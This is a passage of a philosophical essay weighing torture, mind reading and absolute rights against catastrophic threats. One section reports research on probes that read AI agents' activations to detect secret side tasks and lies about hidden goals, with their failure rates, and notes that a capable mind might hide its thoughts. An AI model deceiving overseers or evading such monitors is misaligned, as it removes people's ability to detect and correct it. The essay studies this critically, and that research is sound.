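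Rejali thinks the main problem is the prisoner who knows nothing. An informed prisoner may lie under torture, but might also lie in an ordinary interview. An ignorant one can stop the pain only by making something up, and investigators then lose time checking it. Investigators are also bad at recognising the truth. In experiments, police officers correctly distinguished lies from true statements between 45 and 65 per cent of the time, when guessing would have scored 50. In the 1970s the Chilean secret police gave electric shocks to Sheila Cassidy, a British doctor, until she named priests who had helped the opposition. Her devout interrogators could not believe that priests would do this and tortured her for another week. By the time they accepted her answer, she could no longer remember where the safe house was.

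In a 2008 talk on his book *Torture and Democracy*, Rejali used records from Project Phoenix, the CIA's wartime programme in Vietnam, to estimate how many tortured prisoners might know nothing. The records suggest that interrogators tortured between 20 and 78 innocent people for each guilty one, depending on how analysts decided afterwards who had been innocent.

Rejali compares torture with other ways of finding people, and concludes that informers and public cooperation find them and that torture drives both away. After the Czech resistance killed the Nazi governor Reinhard Heydrich in 1942, the Gestapo arrested, tortured and killed more than 7,500 people. It caught the assassins when a member of the resistance walked into its headquarters and betrayed them for a reward. But the massacres may also have frightened the informer into coming forward, so the case does not cleanly separate the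 effect of the reward from the effect of the terror.

The political scientist Ron Hassner objects to all such comparisons because nobody has tested torture against other methods under the same conditions. His evidence comes from the Spanish Inquisition's detailed records of what prisoners said. One manuscript covers 1,046 cases in Toledo between 1575 and 1610. According to a blog post on his research, *The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020), the inquisitors tortured 123 of these suspects, 29 per cent of whom confessed. Every confession matched what the court already knew closely enough to secure a conviction. Hassner's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020), adds that tortured and untortured witnesses gave corresponding accounts of people, places and events.

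Hassner (2022), writing about *Anatomy of Torture*, describes Violante Rodríguez, whom inquisitors arrested in Mexico in April 1595 for secretly practising Judaism. Three people had already accused her, and more did during her first nine months in prison. The inquisitors did not torture her until January 1596, when she named five others, including her own daughter. In her group of twelve, torture produced only names that the court had already heard from someone else.

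Agreement with earlier testimony is good evidence only if the earlier testimony was true. The historian Soyer (2017) calls statements under torture highly unreliable and often invented to please the torturer. He cites an eighteenth-century Portuguese nobleman who described the Inquisition as a "factory" for turning Christians into Jews. Hassner's partial answer is that the inquisitors usually asked no questions and only told prisoners to tell the truth, so prisoners had little to copy. But a prisoner could probably guess what kind of story an inquisitor wanted. The records also cannot show how many of the 71 per cent who stayed silent were innocent and how many held out.

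If Hassner is right, torture can produce the truth, but this helps the ticking-bomb argument very little, because the inquisitors had months, a file of earlier statements and no urgent need for anything new. Hassner writes on his page *Intelligence and Interrogation* that torture has never located a ticking bomb and never will. The prediction is too strong, since coercion produced a true answer in both German kidnappings, where the police could check it by going to the location given. Answering questions about the book, Hassner (2022) urges extreme caution in applying the Inquisition's record to the present. He thinks American interrogators also obtained modest corroborating intelligence, slowly. The Senate committee judged the CIA's claimed successes more harshly.

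### Pain and memory

In *On the Imposition of Torture, an Extreme Stressor State, to Extract Information*, the neuroscientist Shane O'Mara argues that severe and repeated stress impairs the brain systems for memory and planning, and that torture is therefore likely to make true recall harder. Trinity College Dublin's *Why Torture Doesn't Work*, which presents his book, acknowledges that there are no scientific studies of torture itself, so he relies on research into sleep loss, fear, starvation, cold and similar stresses.

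That research gives him qualified support. Stress can affect a memory when a person first forms it or when they later try to recall it, and mainly the second matters for a captive who learned the bomb's location before the arrest. *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory* reports that acute stress during recall generally impairs memory, but that findings conflict on stress during the original event. *Correcting myths about stress and memory* describes a survey of 73 memory experts in which large majorities agreed that very high stress makes eyewitness testimony less accurate, but only 61 per cent thought the claim reliable enough to present in court.

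The damage probably matters more for some questions than for others. An exhausted prisoner may confuse dates and faces, or forget an address as Cassidy did. Someone who hid a bomb that morning has only one vivid fact to remember, and Gäfgen had no trouble recalling the pond.

### The torturer's two promises

A captive with a perfect memory still has to decide whether talking will end the pain. The economists Baliga and Ely model this decision as a game in *Torture and the Commitment Problem* (2016). The captive either knows nothing or knows several facts that the torturer can check, such as the addresses of bombs. The torturer starts with an estimate of how likely the captive is to be informed. Torture hurts the captive and also burdens the torturer, whether through moral revulsion, the risk of prosecution or the loss of time that could go to another suspect.

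If torturers could bind themselves in advance, the solution would be simple. They would demand a certain amount of information, threaten just enough pain to make silence the worse choice, and keep their word either way. Real torturers can reconsider at any moment, which creates two problems:

1. The captive gives up one address. The torturer now knows that the captive is informed and probably knows more.
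2. More lives are at stake, so the argument that justified starting the torture also justifies continuing it. A promise to stop is not credible.
3. The captive foresees this and has less reason to give up the first address.
4. If the captive says nothing, the torturer becomes less sure that there is anything to learn.
5. Torturing someone who probably knows nothing is costly and hard to defend. A threat to go on indefinitely is not credible either.
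6. An informed captive can therefore gain by staying silent until the torturer gives up.

The fourth step follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Let μ be the probability that the captive is informed, and q the probability that an informed captive would talk in the current round. After a silent round, the probability that the captive is informed falls to μ(1 − q) / (1 − μq). If μ starts at one half and q stays at one half, this probability falls to a third after one silent round, a fifth after two and a ninth after three.

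Baliga and Ely use this decline to limit how long torture can last. Let c be the torturer's cost for each round, Δ the captive's cost, and μ₀ the starting probability. The torturer will use at most K rounds on a silent captive, where K is the largest whole number k for which

(1 − μ₀) × [c/(Δ + c) + c/(2Δ + c) + … + c/(kΔ + c)] ≤ μ₀.

Suppose a round of torture is as bad for the torturer as for the captive. A torturer who is 50 per cent sure of the captive can then credibly threaten at most two rounds, and one who is 75 per cent sure can threaten at most 29. If the torturer can credibly threaten at most K rounds, and each does the captive an amount of harm Δ, the captive will give up information worth at most KΔ to them, however many lives are at stake.

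A round is the shortest stretch of torture to which the torturer can commit. Twenty-nine rounds last about a month if each round is a day, but less than half an hour if the torturer reconsiders every minute. K stays the same as the rounds get shorter, so the threat shrinks and the value of torture to the torturer approaches zero.

A known deadline makes this worse, because the torturer can credibly begin only shortly before the bomb goes off. Employing someone who enjoys torture makes the threat to continue more believable but the promise to stop less believable. Paying for information works better, since the interrogator can hand over a little money for each fact and neither side has to trust the other for long. Baliga and Ely quote an al-Qaeda training manual that fits the model, warning members that revealing a little would only bring more torture.

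The model assumes that the captive calculates, which people in agony may not do. It also fits the Frankfurt case poorly, because Gäfgen had one secret that the police wanted. Once they had it they had no reason to hurt him, so their implied promise to stop was believable. The ticking-bomb case stipulates that the police are certain their captive knows something. If μ₀ is 1, his silence raises no doubts and the ceiling disappears, although the model then allows any outcome from no information to all of it. Its pessimistic result therefore applies mainly to interrogators who only suspect that a prisoner knows something, which is the usual situation.

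Mind reading would avoid both problems if it did not need the subject's cooperation. Without pain to escape, an innocent mind would not be pushed to invent a plot. Overseers could still misread what they see.

### Reading people and AI systems

Human brain scans usually need the subject's cooperation, and Horiuchi cites work by Han and Chen, who argue that the results also depend on calibration to the individual. Activity in a brain region does not prove that a particular mental process is under way, because the inference depends on how specific the region is to that process and how likely the process was to begin with. Inference from writing has also been weak, even for personality traits, which are much less specific than a plan. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated people's traits from old Facebook posts, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's own reports, so they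 accounted for roughly 8 per cent of the variation.

Researchers have much better access to AI systems, because they can record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small program trained to classify those numbers, for example as coming from a lie or an honest answer. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement the model had good reason to know was false.

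They then tested the probes on AI agents instructed to pursue a secret side task while working for a user. After each action, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's readings for "yes" and "no". They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen guilty step a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. In one set of 14 scenarios, the best probe scored 98.7 per cent, against 97.7 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. In a second set the scores were 98.0 and 97.6, so reading the internal states added little to watching what the agents did.

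Another experiment gives stronger evidence that probes can detect something hidden. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on two models that denied having the same secret goal. One had been trained to have the goal and was lying, while the other was telling the truth. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and an outside reader could not have told which were lies. The probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. This was a rapid improvement, since Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in this setting earlier in 2026.

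But the researchers knew the right answers because they knew how each model had been trained. *Telling FIBS* also describes its training data as largely artificial. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) centers on whether a model has any consistent internal mechanism that is active whenever it deceives. A probe might respond to false sentences in general, whoever produced them, rather than to deception. Such a probe would do well in many tests but fail on a mind that misled people with true statements.

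A probe with a high AUROC can also have a poor detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsification by agents running on Google's Gemini. With the threshold set to flag 2 per cent of neutral turns by mistake, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive runs. At 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent. The probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which the researchers recorded while replaying the Gemini transcripts through it.

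None of these systems was trying to design a weapon, and a capable future mind might conceal its thoughts from whoever was reading them.

### One billion minds

Even a far more accurate test would produce mostly false positives when looking for something very rare. Suppose there are one billion digital minds, 1,000 of which are designing a weapon, and a test catches 99 per cent of the designers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 990 designers and miss ten, but it would also flag about one million innocent minds, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right.

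Overseers who treated a flag as proof would be wrong 999 times out of 1,000, even though their test is very unlikely to flag any particular innocent mind. With the weaker rates from *AgentDecept* (18.9 per cent detection and 1 per cent false alarms), they would catch 189 designers and flag about ten million innocent minds.

Independent suspicion changes the result more than a modest improvement in the test would. Suppose overseers use the original test only on minds that have, for instance, requested dangerous data their work did not require:

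| Minds tested | Designers among them | Designers flagged | Innocent minds flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000,000 (all) | 1,000 | 990 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |
| 100,000 (weak suspicion) | 100 | 99 | about 100 | about 50% |
| 10,000 (stronger suspicion) | 100 | 99 | about 10 | about 91% |

The test is the same in every row. A flag multiplies the odds that a mind is a designer by 990, because designers are 990 times as likely as innocent minds to trigger it. This raises odds of about one in a million to about one in a thousand, and odds of one in a hundred to about ten to one.

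The suspicion has to rest on evidence that the test does not also respond to. If overseers suspect a mind because it works on viruses, and thoughts about viruses tend to set off the test, they are partly counting the same fact twice. Suppose this overlap raises the false-alarm rate among the 10,000 suspects from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The test flags 495 innocent minds along with the 99 designers, so only one flag in six is correct.

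Searching only suspects can also leave most designers untested. In the last two rows of the table, 900 of the 1,000 designers are outside the group. Testing everyone instead would produce a million false alarms. That might be tolerable if a flag led only to a second, different test whose errors were unrelated to those of the first, but it would be much worse if a flag led to deletion. After a second test of the same accuracy, about 980 designers and 1,000 innocent minds would still be flagged.

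The objection that torture is unreliable therefore applies partly to mind reading. Rejali's figure for torture, 20 to 78 innocent people for each guilty one, is a better ratio than mind reading's thousand to one, but torture harms each innocent person far more. Torture also produces false accusations, as it did in the CIA's programme, whereas misreading someone's mind does not make them accuse anyone.

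### Knowing, imagining and intending

The example so far assumes that the test detects designers. In practice, it might detect only knowledge of how to build a weapon. Suppose that a million harmless minds have this knowledge, besides the 1,000 designers. A test that detected the knowledge without error would flag 1,001,000 minds, and again only about one in a thousand would be a designer.

Three future minds might have worked out the same way to make a virus more deadly. The first learned it while studying past outbreaks and has no plans to use it. The second is imagining an attack to decide which drugs hospitals should stock. The third intends to send the recipe to a laboratory. In Chalmers's terms, the first has a belief, the second a supposition and the third an intention.

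Chalmers also separates attitudes that are active at a given moment from those that are stored. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. He suggests that a neural network's active attitudes would be in its activations and its stored ones in its weights, the settings it keeps after training. A single reading of the activations could miss a mind that means to release a weapon next month but is currently thinking about chess, and it could flag a mind that is picturing an attack it would never carry out.

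The probes in *Telling FIBS* look for statements that a model believes to be false, not for intent. Overseers might still ask a mind whether it intends to build a weapon and check whether it believes its own denial, much as the researchers did with the secret goals. That would work only if the mind knew its own intentions. A mind that had not yet decided could honestly say no and then decide to build one the next day.

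Police who learn where a bomb is can go and look. Overseers who find a design can check whether it would work, but to check an intention they would have to look for something the mind had done, such as contacting a laboratory or ordering materials. Evidence of that kind could have justified suspicion before anyone read its thoughts.

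## Whether a threat to all of humanity overrides an absolute right

Overseers who suspected a future digital mind of designing a weapon would usually have weak evidence. Someone who wants to read the mind can argue that weak evidence is enough when the weapon could kill everyone. A defender of an absolute right has to reply that even strong evidence would not justify reading it. The philosopher Alan Gewirth defended an absolute right even in a case where the threat is clear and a whole city may die.

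### Abrams and his mother

In *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981, reprinted in Nino's 1992 anthology *Rights*), Gewirth imagines political extremists who have proved to the public that they have nuclear weapons. They threaten to destroy a large city unless Abrams, a young lawyer who lives there, tortures his mother to death in public. Gewirth argues that Abrams must refuse, because her right not to be tortured to death by her son is absolute.

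Gewirth finds three familiar defences of Abrams's refusal inadequate. The first is that Abrams would foresee the deaths in the city but not intend them. A company that puts carcinogens in food does not intend deaths either, yet it is responsible for them. The second is that he would be letting people die, not killing them, but the same is true of someone who refuses to throw a rope to a drowning man. The third is that he would be refusing out of respect for his mother, but the people in the city could ask why he had not shown them the same respect.

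Gewirth's own defence is the principle of the intervening action. If one person's action or refusal leads a second person to harm a third, the first is not morally responsible for the harm, provided the second understands the situation and causes the harm intentionally or recklessly. The terrorists, not Abrams, would therefore be responsible for destroying the city. Gewirth compares Abrams with Martin Luther King, whose critics blamed him for riots and deaths that followed civil rights demonstrations. Gewirth thinks King's opponents were to blame.

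Gewirth calls his view "concrete absolutism" and still wants the authorities to try to save the city by negotiating with the terrorists while searching for them. He adds that people who make such threats may not keep their word, and that giving in would probably lead to further demands. But *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022), a set of Pomona College class notes, interprets him as saying that Abrams must still refuse if nothing else works.

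The philosopher Jerrold Levinson criticised the article in the same journal in 1982, and Gewirth answered there in *There are absolute rights* (1982).

One difficulty, raised in the class discussion at Pomona College, is that the principle applies to any refusal, even when complying would violate nobody's rights. If the terrorists had only asked Abrams to break a lunch date, and he had refused and they had destroyed the city, the principle would clear him completely. Yet Gewirth says that breaking an unimportant promise to save hostages would obviously be right. The mother's protection must therefore come from another of his claims, that nobody may protect some people's rights by violating a right that is at least as important, however many people would benefit. Someone who thinks the numbers matter will reject that claim, and the terrorists' blame gives them no reason to accept it.

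The principle also applies only if somebody else causes the deaths. If hundreds of people will die of a disease unless someone violates one person's rights, there is no intervening action, so the principle can't be used to decide the case. The same problem would arise if a natural pandemic threatened all of humanity.

### When the suspect is the designer

Abrams's mother is innocent, and the danger comes from other people. If a digital mind is designing a weapon, however, the overseers would be infringing the rights of the one responsible for the threat.

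Gewirth's principle seems to excuse too much. If overseers refuse to read the mind and it later releases the weapon, the principle seems to excuse them because the release is the mind's own deliberate act. It would equally excuse a police officer who ignored a murder plot, because a murderer always acts between the officer's neglect and the death. It could even excuse the mind that designed the weapon if that mind published a recipe and a terrorist knowingly used it, since the terrorist's action comes between the recipe and the deaths. Most people would blame the mind as well as the terrorist, and would blame the overseers too if they had ignored good evidence.

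The overseers are also more closely connected to the danger than Abrams is. They may have created the mind and are supplying the computers it runs on, whereas Abrams did not arm the terrorists.

The absolute right that Gewirth defends is the right of innocent persons not to become "the intended victims of a homicidal project". It would not cover a mind suspected of designing weapons, because reading a mind kills nobody and, if the suspicion is correct, the mind is not innocent. Gewirth adds a more general prohibition on degrading people, including the guilty. That would be a reason not to torture a bomber, but it would protect the suspected mind only if painless reading degrades it, and the size of the weapon doesn't help settle whether it does.

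Gewirth's practical advice applies better here. The overseers should look for alternatives, such as pausing the mind or cutting its connections. His warning about further demands is less relevant, because a mind working in secret has not demanded anything.

### Eight hundred lives for one reading

The argument on the other side is a calculation of expected value, the same multiplication of lives by chances that a utilitarian can apply to torture. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is right, q the probability that reading the mind would then prevent the attack, and N the number of people who would otherwise die. Suppose the suspicion has only a one-in-a-million chance of being right, reading has a 10 per cent chance of preventing the attack, and all eight billion people alive are at risk:

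p × q × N = 0.000001 × 0.1 × 8,000,000,000 = 800

Reading one person's mind therefore saves 800 lives in expectation, although that person is almost certainly innocent. If 800 people were trapped in a building and someone could rescue them by reading one mind, few people would object.

The expected benefit depends heavily on the stakes. With the same probabilities, reading one suspect's mind to stop a bomb that would kill 10,000 people in London would save a thousandth of a life in expectation. Harsh measures against a suspect may be justified for an ordinary bomb if the evidence is strong, but the threat of extinction seems to justify them with hardly any evidence.

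The result is more extreme if future people count. Suppose humanity would otherwise have ten million billion descendants. One reading would then be worth a billion lives, and it is hard to think of anything overseers could do to a single mind that would be as bad as a billion deaths.

The same calculation also justifies reading every mind. Suppose one of a million minds is designing the weapon, and the overseers don't know which. None has done anything suspicious, but each has the same one-in-a-million chance of being the designer that justified the first reading. Reading all of them would save an expected 800 million lives.

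The argument would also justify torture. If torture were much less effective than mind reading, and prevented the attack only 1 per cent of the time even with the right captive, torturing someone on a one-in-a-million suspicion would still save 80 lives in expectation. Of every million people tortured on such suspicions, about 999,999 would be innocent. The argument holds unless torturing one person is at least as bad as 80 deaths, so an advocate of mind reading cannot block it just by pointing out that torture does far more harm. If torture were as effective as the reading and as bad as one death, a suspicion of about one in 800 million would justify it.

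However, the expected lives saved by each reading can't always be added up. The last section imagined a billion minds, including 1,000 designers, so each mind again has a one-in-a-million chance of being a designer. Adding 800 lives for each reading gives 800 billion, a hundred times the number of people alive, because the sum counts the same people repeatedly. If every designer could kill everyone, stopping one would save nobody unless the overseers also stopped the other 999, and with a 10 per cent chance of stopping each, they would almost certainly fail.

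### Replies to the sum

A critic can accept the method but object that the calculation leaves out the harm that reading minds might do. Bostrom thought surveillance could help despots stay in power, and the ability to read minds could help them more. Suppose a permanent world tyranny would be half as bad as the death of everyone. A reading that reduces the chance of extinction by one in ten million would then do more harm than good if it also raised the chance of such a tyranny by more than one in five million. The calculation should also include the harm from mistakes, since overseers might erase an innocent mind that was about to find a cure for a disease.

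This is a good reply to reading every mind, which would need a vast system and give its operators great power, but it is less convincing against a few readings under strict control. Nobody can estimate the chance of tyranny to within one in five million. Nor can the overseers tell a one-in-a-million suspicion from a one-in-a-billion one, and that difference alone would change the result from 800 lives to less than one. Such figures are too uncertain either to justify reading a mind or to prove that reading it would be wrong.

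Another reply is to require a minimum probability. If overseers could act only when a suspicion had at least a 1 per cent chance of being right, they could neither read everyone's mind nor torture people on a wild guess. Search law works roughly like this. The figure would be arbitrary, as it is for threshold deontology, but any legal standard has that problem.

The case of the million minds is a more serious objection. None of them would reach the minimum, although the overseers know that one of them will kill everyone. If the overseers dismissed the small risk from each mind, they would be ignoring a certain threat. A defender can reply that the minimum is meant to protect a mind that has given nobody a reason to suspect it. That is fair to each mind, but it seems a poor reason to let everyone die. The overseers would do better to look for less intrusive measures that apply to all the minds,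 such as pausing them or checking everything they send out.

A utilitarian might accept the result. This is not absurd for mind reading, especially if the reading is painless and the overseers delete what they learn about innocent minds. It is much harder to accept for torture, because it means torturing people who are almost certainly innocent. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for this kind of reasoning, in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome outweighs everything else.

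Fanaticism also makes people easy to manipulate. Gewirth quotes the philosopher Philippa Foot's remark that anyone who wants us to do wrong "has only to threaten" to do something worse. Under the expected-value argument, the threat hardly needs to be credible. If a stranger claimed to have a doomsday weapon and demanded that the police torture a prisoner, a one-in-a-million chance that the stranger was telling the truth would be enough to justify the torture. A utilitarian can plausibly answer that giving in would encourage others to make the same threat, but the refusal then depends on another guess about small probabilities.

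The expected-value argument also justifies torturing a random stranger, so it cannot be a sufficient reason to read a mind. It does show that a threat to humanity can justify acting on weaker evidence than a threat to a city would.

### Absolute rules when the facts are uncertain

Someone who believes in absolute rights can refuse to do the calculation. But absolute rules have a problem with probability, which Smith and Jackson (2006) raised in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, a skier is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person. The skier is innocent if the avalanche is an accident, but nobody knows whether it is.

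The uncertainty here is about whether the act would break the rule. In the expected-value example, it was about whether the catastrophe would happen. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three ways an absolutist could respond:

- **Allow no risk of breaking the rule.** Courts could then never punish anyone, because any defendant might be innocent.
- **Apply the rule only when a breach is certain.** It would then hardly ever apply, because almost nothing is certain.
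- **Set a maximum risk.** The rule would then forbid an act only if the chance of a breach was above that level.

Setting a maximum permissible risk of killing an innocent person leads to a paradox. Suppose the maximum is 5 per cent, and there are two skiers on different slopes, each threatening ten people and each with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. Shooting either skier is permissible, whether or not the rescuer also shoots the other. But if the rescuer shoots both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 per cent, which is above the maximum, so shooting both is forbidden.

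The overseers of a digital mind would face this problem if they were unsure whether it had moral status. If they could take no risk, they could never inspect a program that might have rights. If the right applied only when they were certain that a program had it, it would protect no digital mind, because nobody could be certain. If they could accept a risk of up to 5 per cent, they could inspect 1,000 different programs, each with a 4 per cent chance of having rights, and would probably violate the rights of about forty.

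One possible solution is to apply the maximum permitted risk to a whole series of acts. Huemer objects that this would make criminal justice impossible in a large country. Even if each conviction carried only a thousandth of the permitted risk, the combined risk from millions of trials would far exceed the limit. If each juror counted only the risks they had personally taken, someone who had already convicted one defendant would need stronger evidence to convict the next.

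The maximum could instead limit the risk to any one person. Huemer tests this with a soldier who can end a war in several ways and may not expose any civilian to more than a 10 per cent risk of death. The soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being a civilian, but may let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians, because each faced only a 10 per cent risk. Under the same limit on mind reading, an agency could read 90 million minds out of a billion if it chose them by lottery, but it could not single out one mind to read on grounds of suspicion.

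Absolutists sometimes limit their rules to intentional harm, since people usually know what they intend even when they can't predict what will happen. That limit doesn't help with the skier, because the rescuer intends to shoot and is uncertain only about whether the skier is innocent.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, sets out five requirements for a model of absolutist choice and argues that the four leading models all fail at least one. His alternative, Filtered Maximization, gives outcomes a "duty value" and first excludes any act whose expected duty value is too low. The agent then chooses the remaining act with the highest expected value overall. The first step could exclude the shot if the skier is probably innocent, however many people it would save. If the skier is probably guilty, the shot could pass, and the ten lives would count in its favour. The model still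 needs a cut-off for expected duty value.

Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach (2019) defend absolutism using ordinary expected utility theory. Their example of an absolutist view is that saving a life matters more than preventing any number of mild headaches. Expected utility theory combines values with probabilities but does not specify what those values are. Suppose preventing one headache is worth ½, a second adds ¼, a third ⅛, and so on, so that the total never reaches 1. If saving a life is worth 10, preventing headaches can never outweigh it. But preventing enough headaches can outweigh removing a 6 per cent risk to a life, which is worth 0.6.

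This also removes the paradox of the two skiers in cases of this kind. Two separate risks of 6 per cent come to about 11.6 per cent, or 1.16, which no number of headaches can outweigh. But the two acts are no longer independent, since preventing a second batch of headaches is worth less once someone has prevented the first. The difficulty comes when the benefit is other people's lives, because protecting one mind's rights absolutely in this way means holding that saving the eight-billionth person is worth almost nothing.

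Huemer prefers to give up absolute rules. If certainly breaking a rule has a weight of W, he gives a probability p of breaking it a weight of p × W. Suppose reading a mind that has moral status is as bad as 1,000 deaths. Saving the 800 lives in the earlier example would not justify reading a system that certainly was such a mind. It would justify reading a system with a 50 per cent chance of being one, because the wrong would then count as only 500 deaths. This approach is consistent and easy to apply, but the protection is no longer absolute. If the suspicion rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, the expected benefit would be 800,000 lives, far more than is needed to justify reading even a system that certainly was such a mind.

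### Two courts on survival

Courts have rarely had to decide whether a basic legal protection still holds when a whole community might be destroyed. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came close on 15 February 2006, when it ruled on a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if someone meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. Parliament had passed the law after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a scare in January 2003, when a man in a stolen motor glider circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash.

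The court struck the power down. It held that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons for this purpose. It also held that shooting down innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and their dignity, because the state would be treating them as objects in order to save others. It made no difference that they would probably die anyway, since the constitution protects a life however little of it is left. The judges also doubted that, in the few minutes they had, officials would know enough about what was happening on board.

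Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2006 that shooting down a hijacked plane would violate the dignity of the innocent people on board. It saw no such violation if the plane carried only the attackers, who could save themselves by giving up the attack. A digital mind that really was designing a weapon would be more like an attacker and an innocent one more like a passenger, though reading an innocent mind would be a much smaller wrong than killing it.

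Some people had argued that citizens may have to sacrifice their lives if that is the only way to save the political community from destruction. The 2006 judgment did not decide whether the constitution contains such a duty, because the law under review was not about attacks meant to abolish the state and its legal order. A weapon that could kill everyone would also destroy the state, so a lawyer could argue that the ruling does not settle that case. But the court did not create an exception by leaving the question open, and it gave no hint that it would approve one.

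The judges also did not decide whether someone who shot down a plane in spite of the ruling would be guilty of a crime. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would give the order anyway if there were no other way to protect people.

The United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether using or threatening to use nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The court's advisory opinion of 8 July 1996 found that this would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but the court could not reach a definite conclusion about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, decided it with his casting vote. Three of the seven who voted against it thought that using nuclear weapons was always unlawful.

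The opinion is awkward for anyone who expects courts to uphold fundamental rules whatever the cost. The judges had said that no state may break the basic rules protecting civilians, yet half of them would not say that those rules forbade a nuclear attack by a state about to be destroyed. But the opinion offers little support for the opposite view either. The court did not say that survival would make such an attack lawful, and the law of armed conflict is quite different from the ban on torture because it already tolerates some civilian deaths. An exception meant to save one country could also help to kill everyone in a nuclear war, and Bedjaoui warned in a separate declaration against putting a state's survival above that of humanity.

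In *Gäfgen*, the European Court of Human Rights allowed no exception to the ban on ill-treatment, even in a national emergency. But the case concerned a police threat against one kidnapper, and no court has had to apply the ban when everyone's life was at stake.
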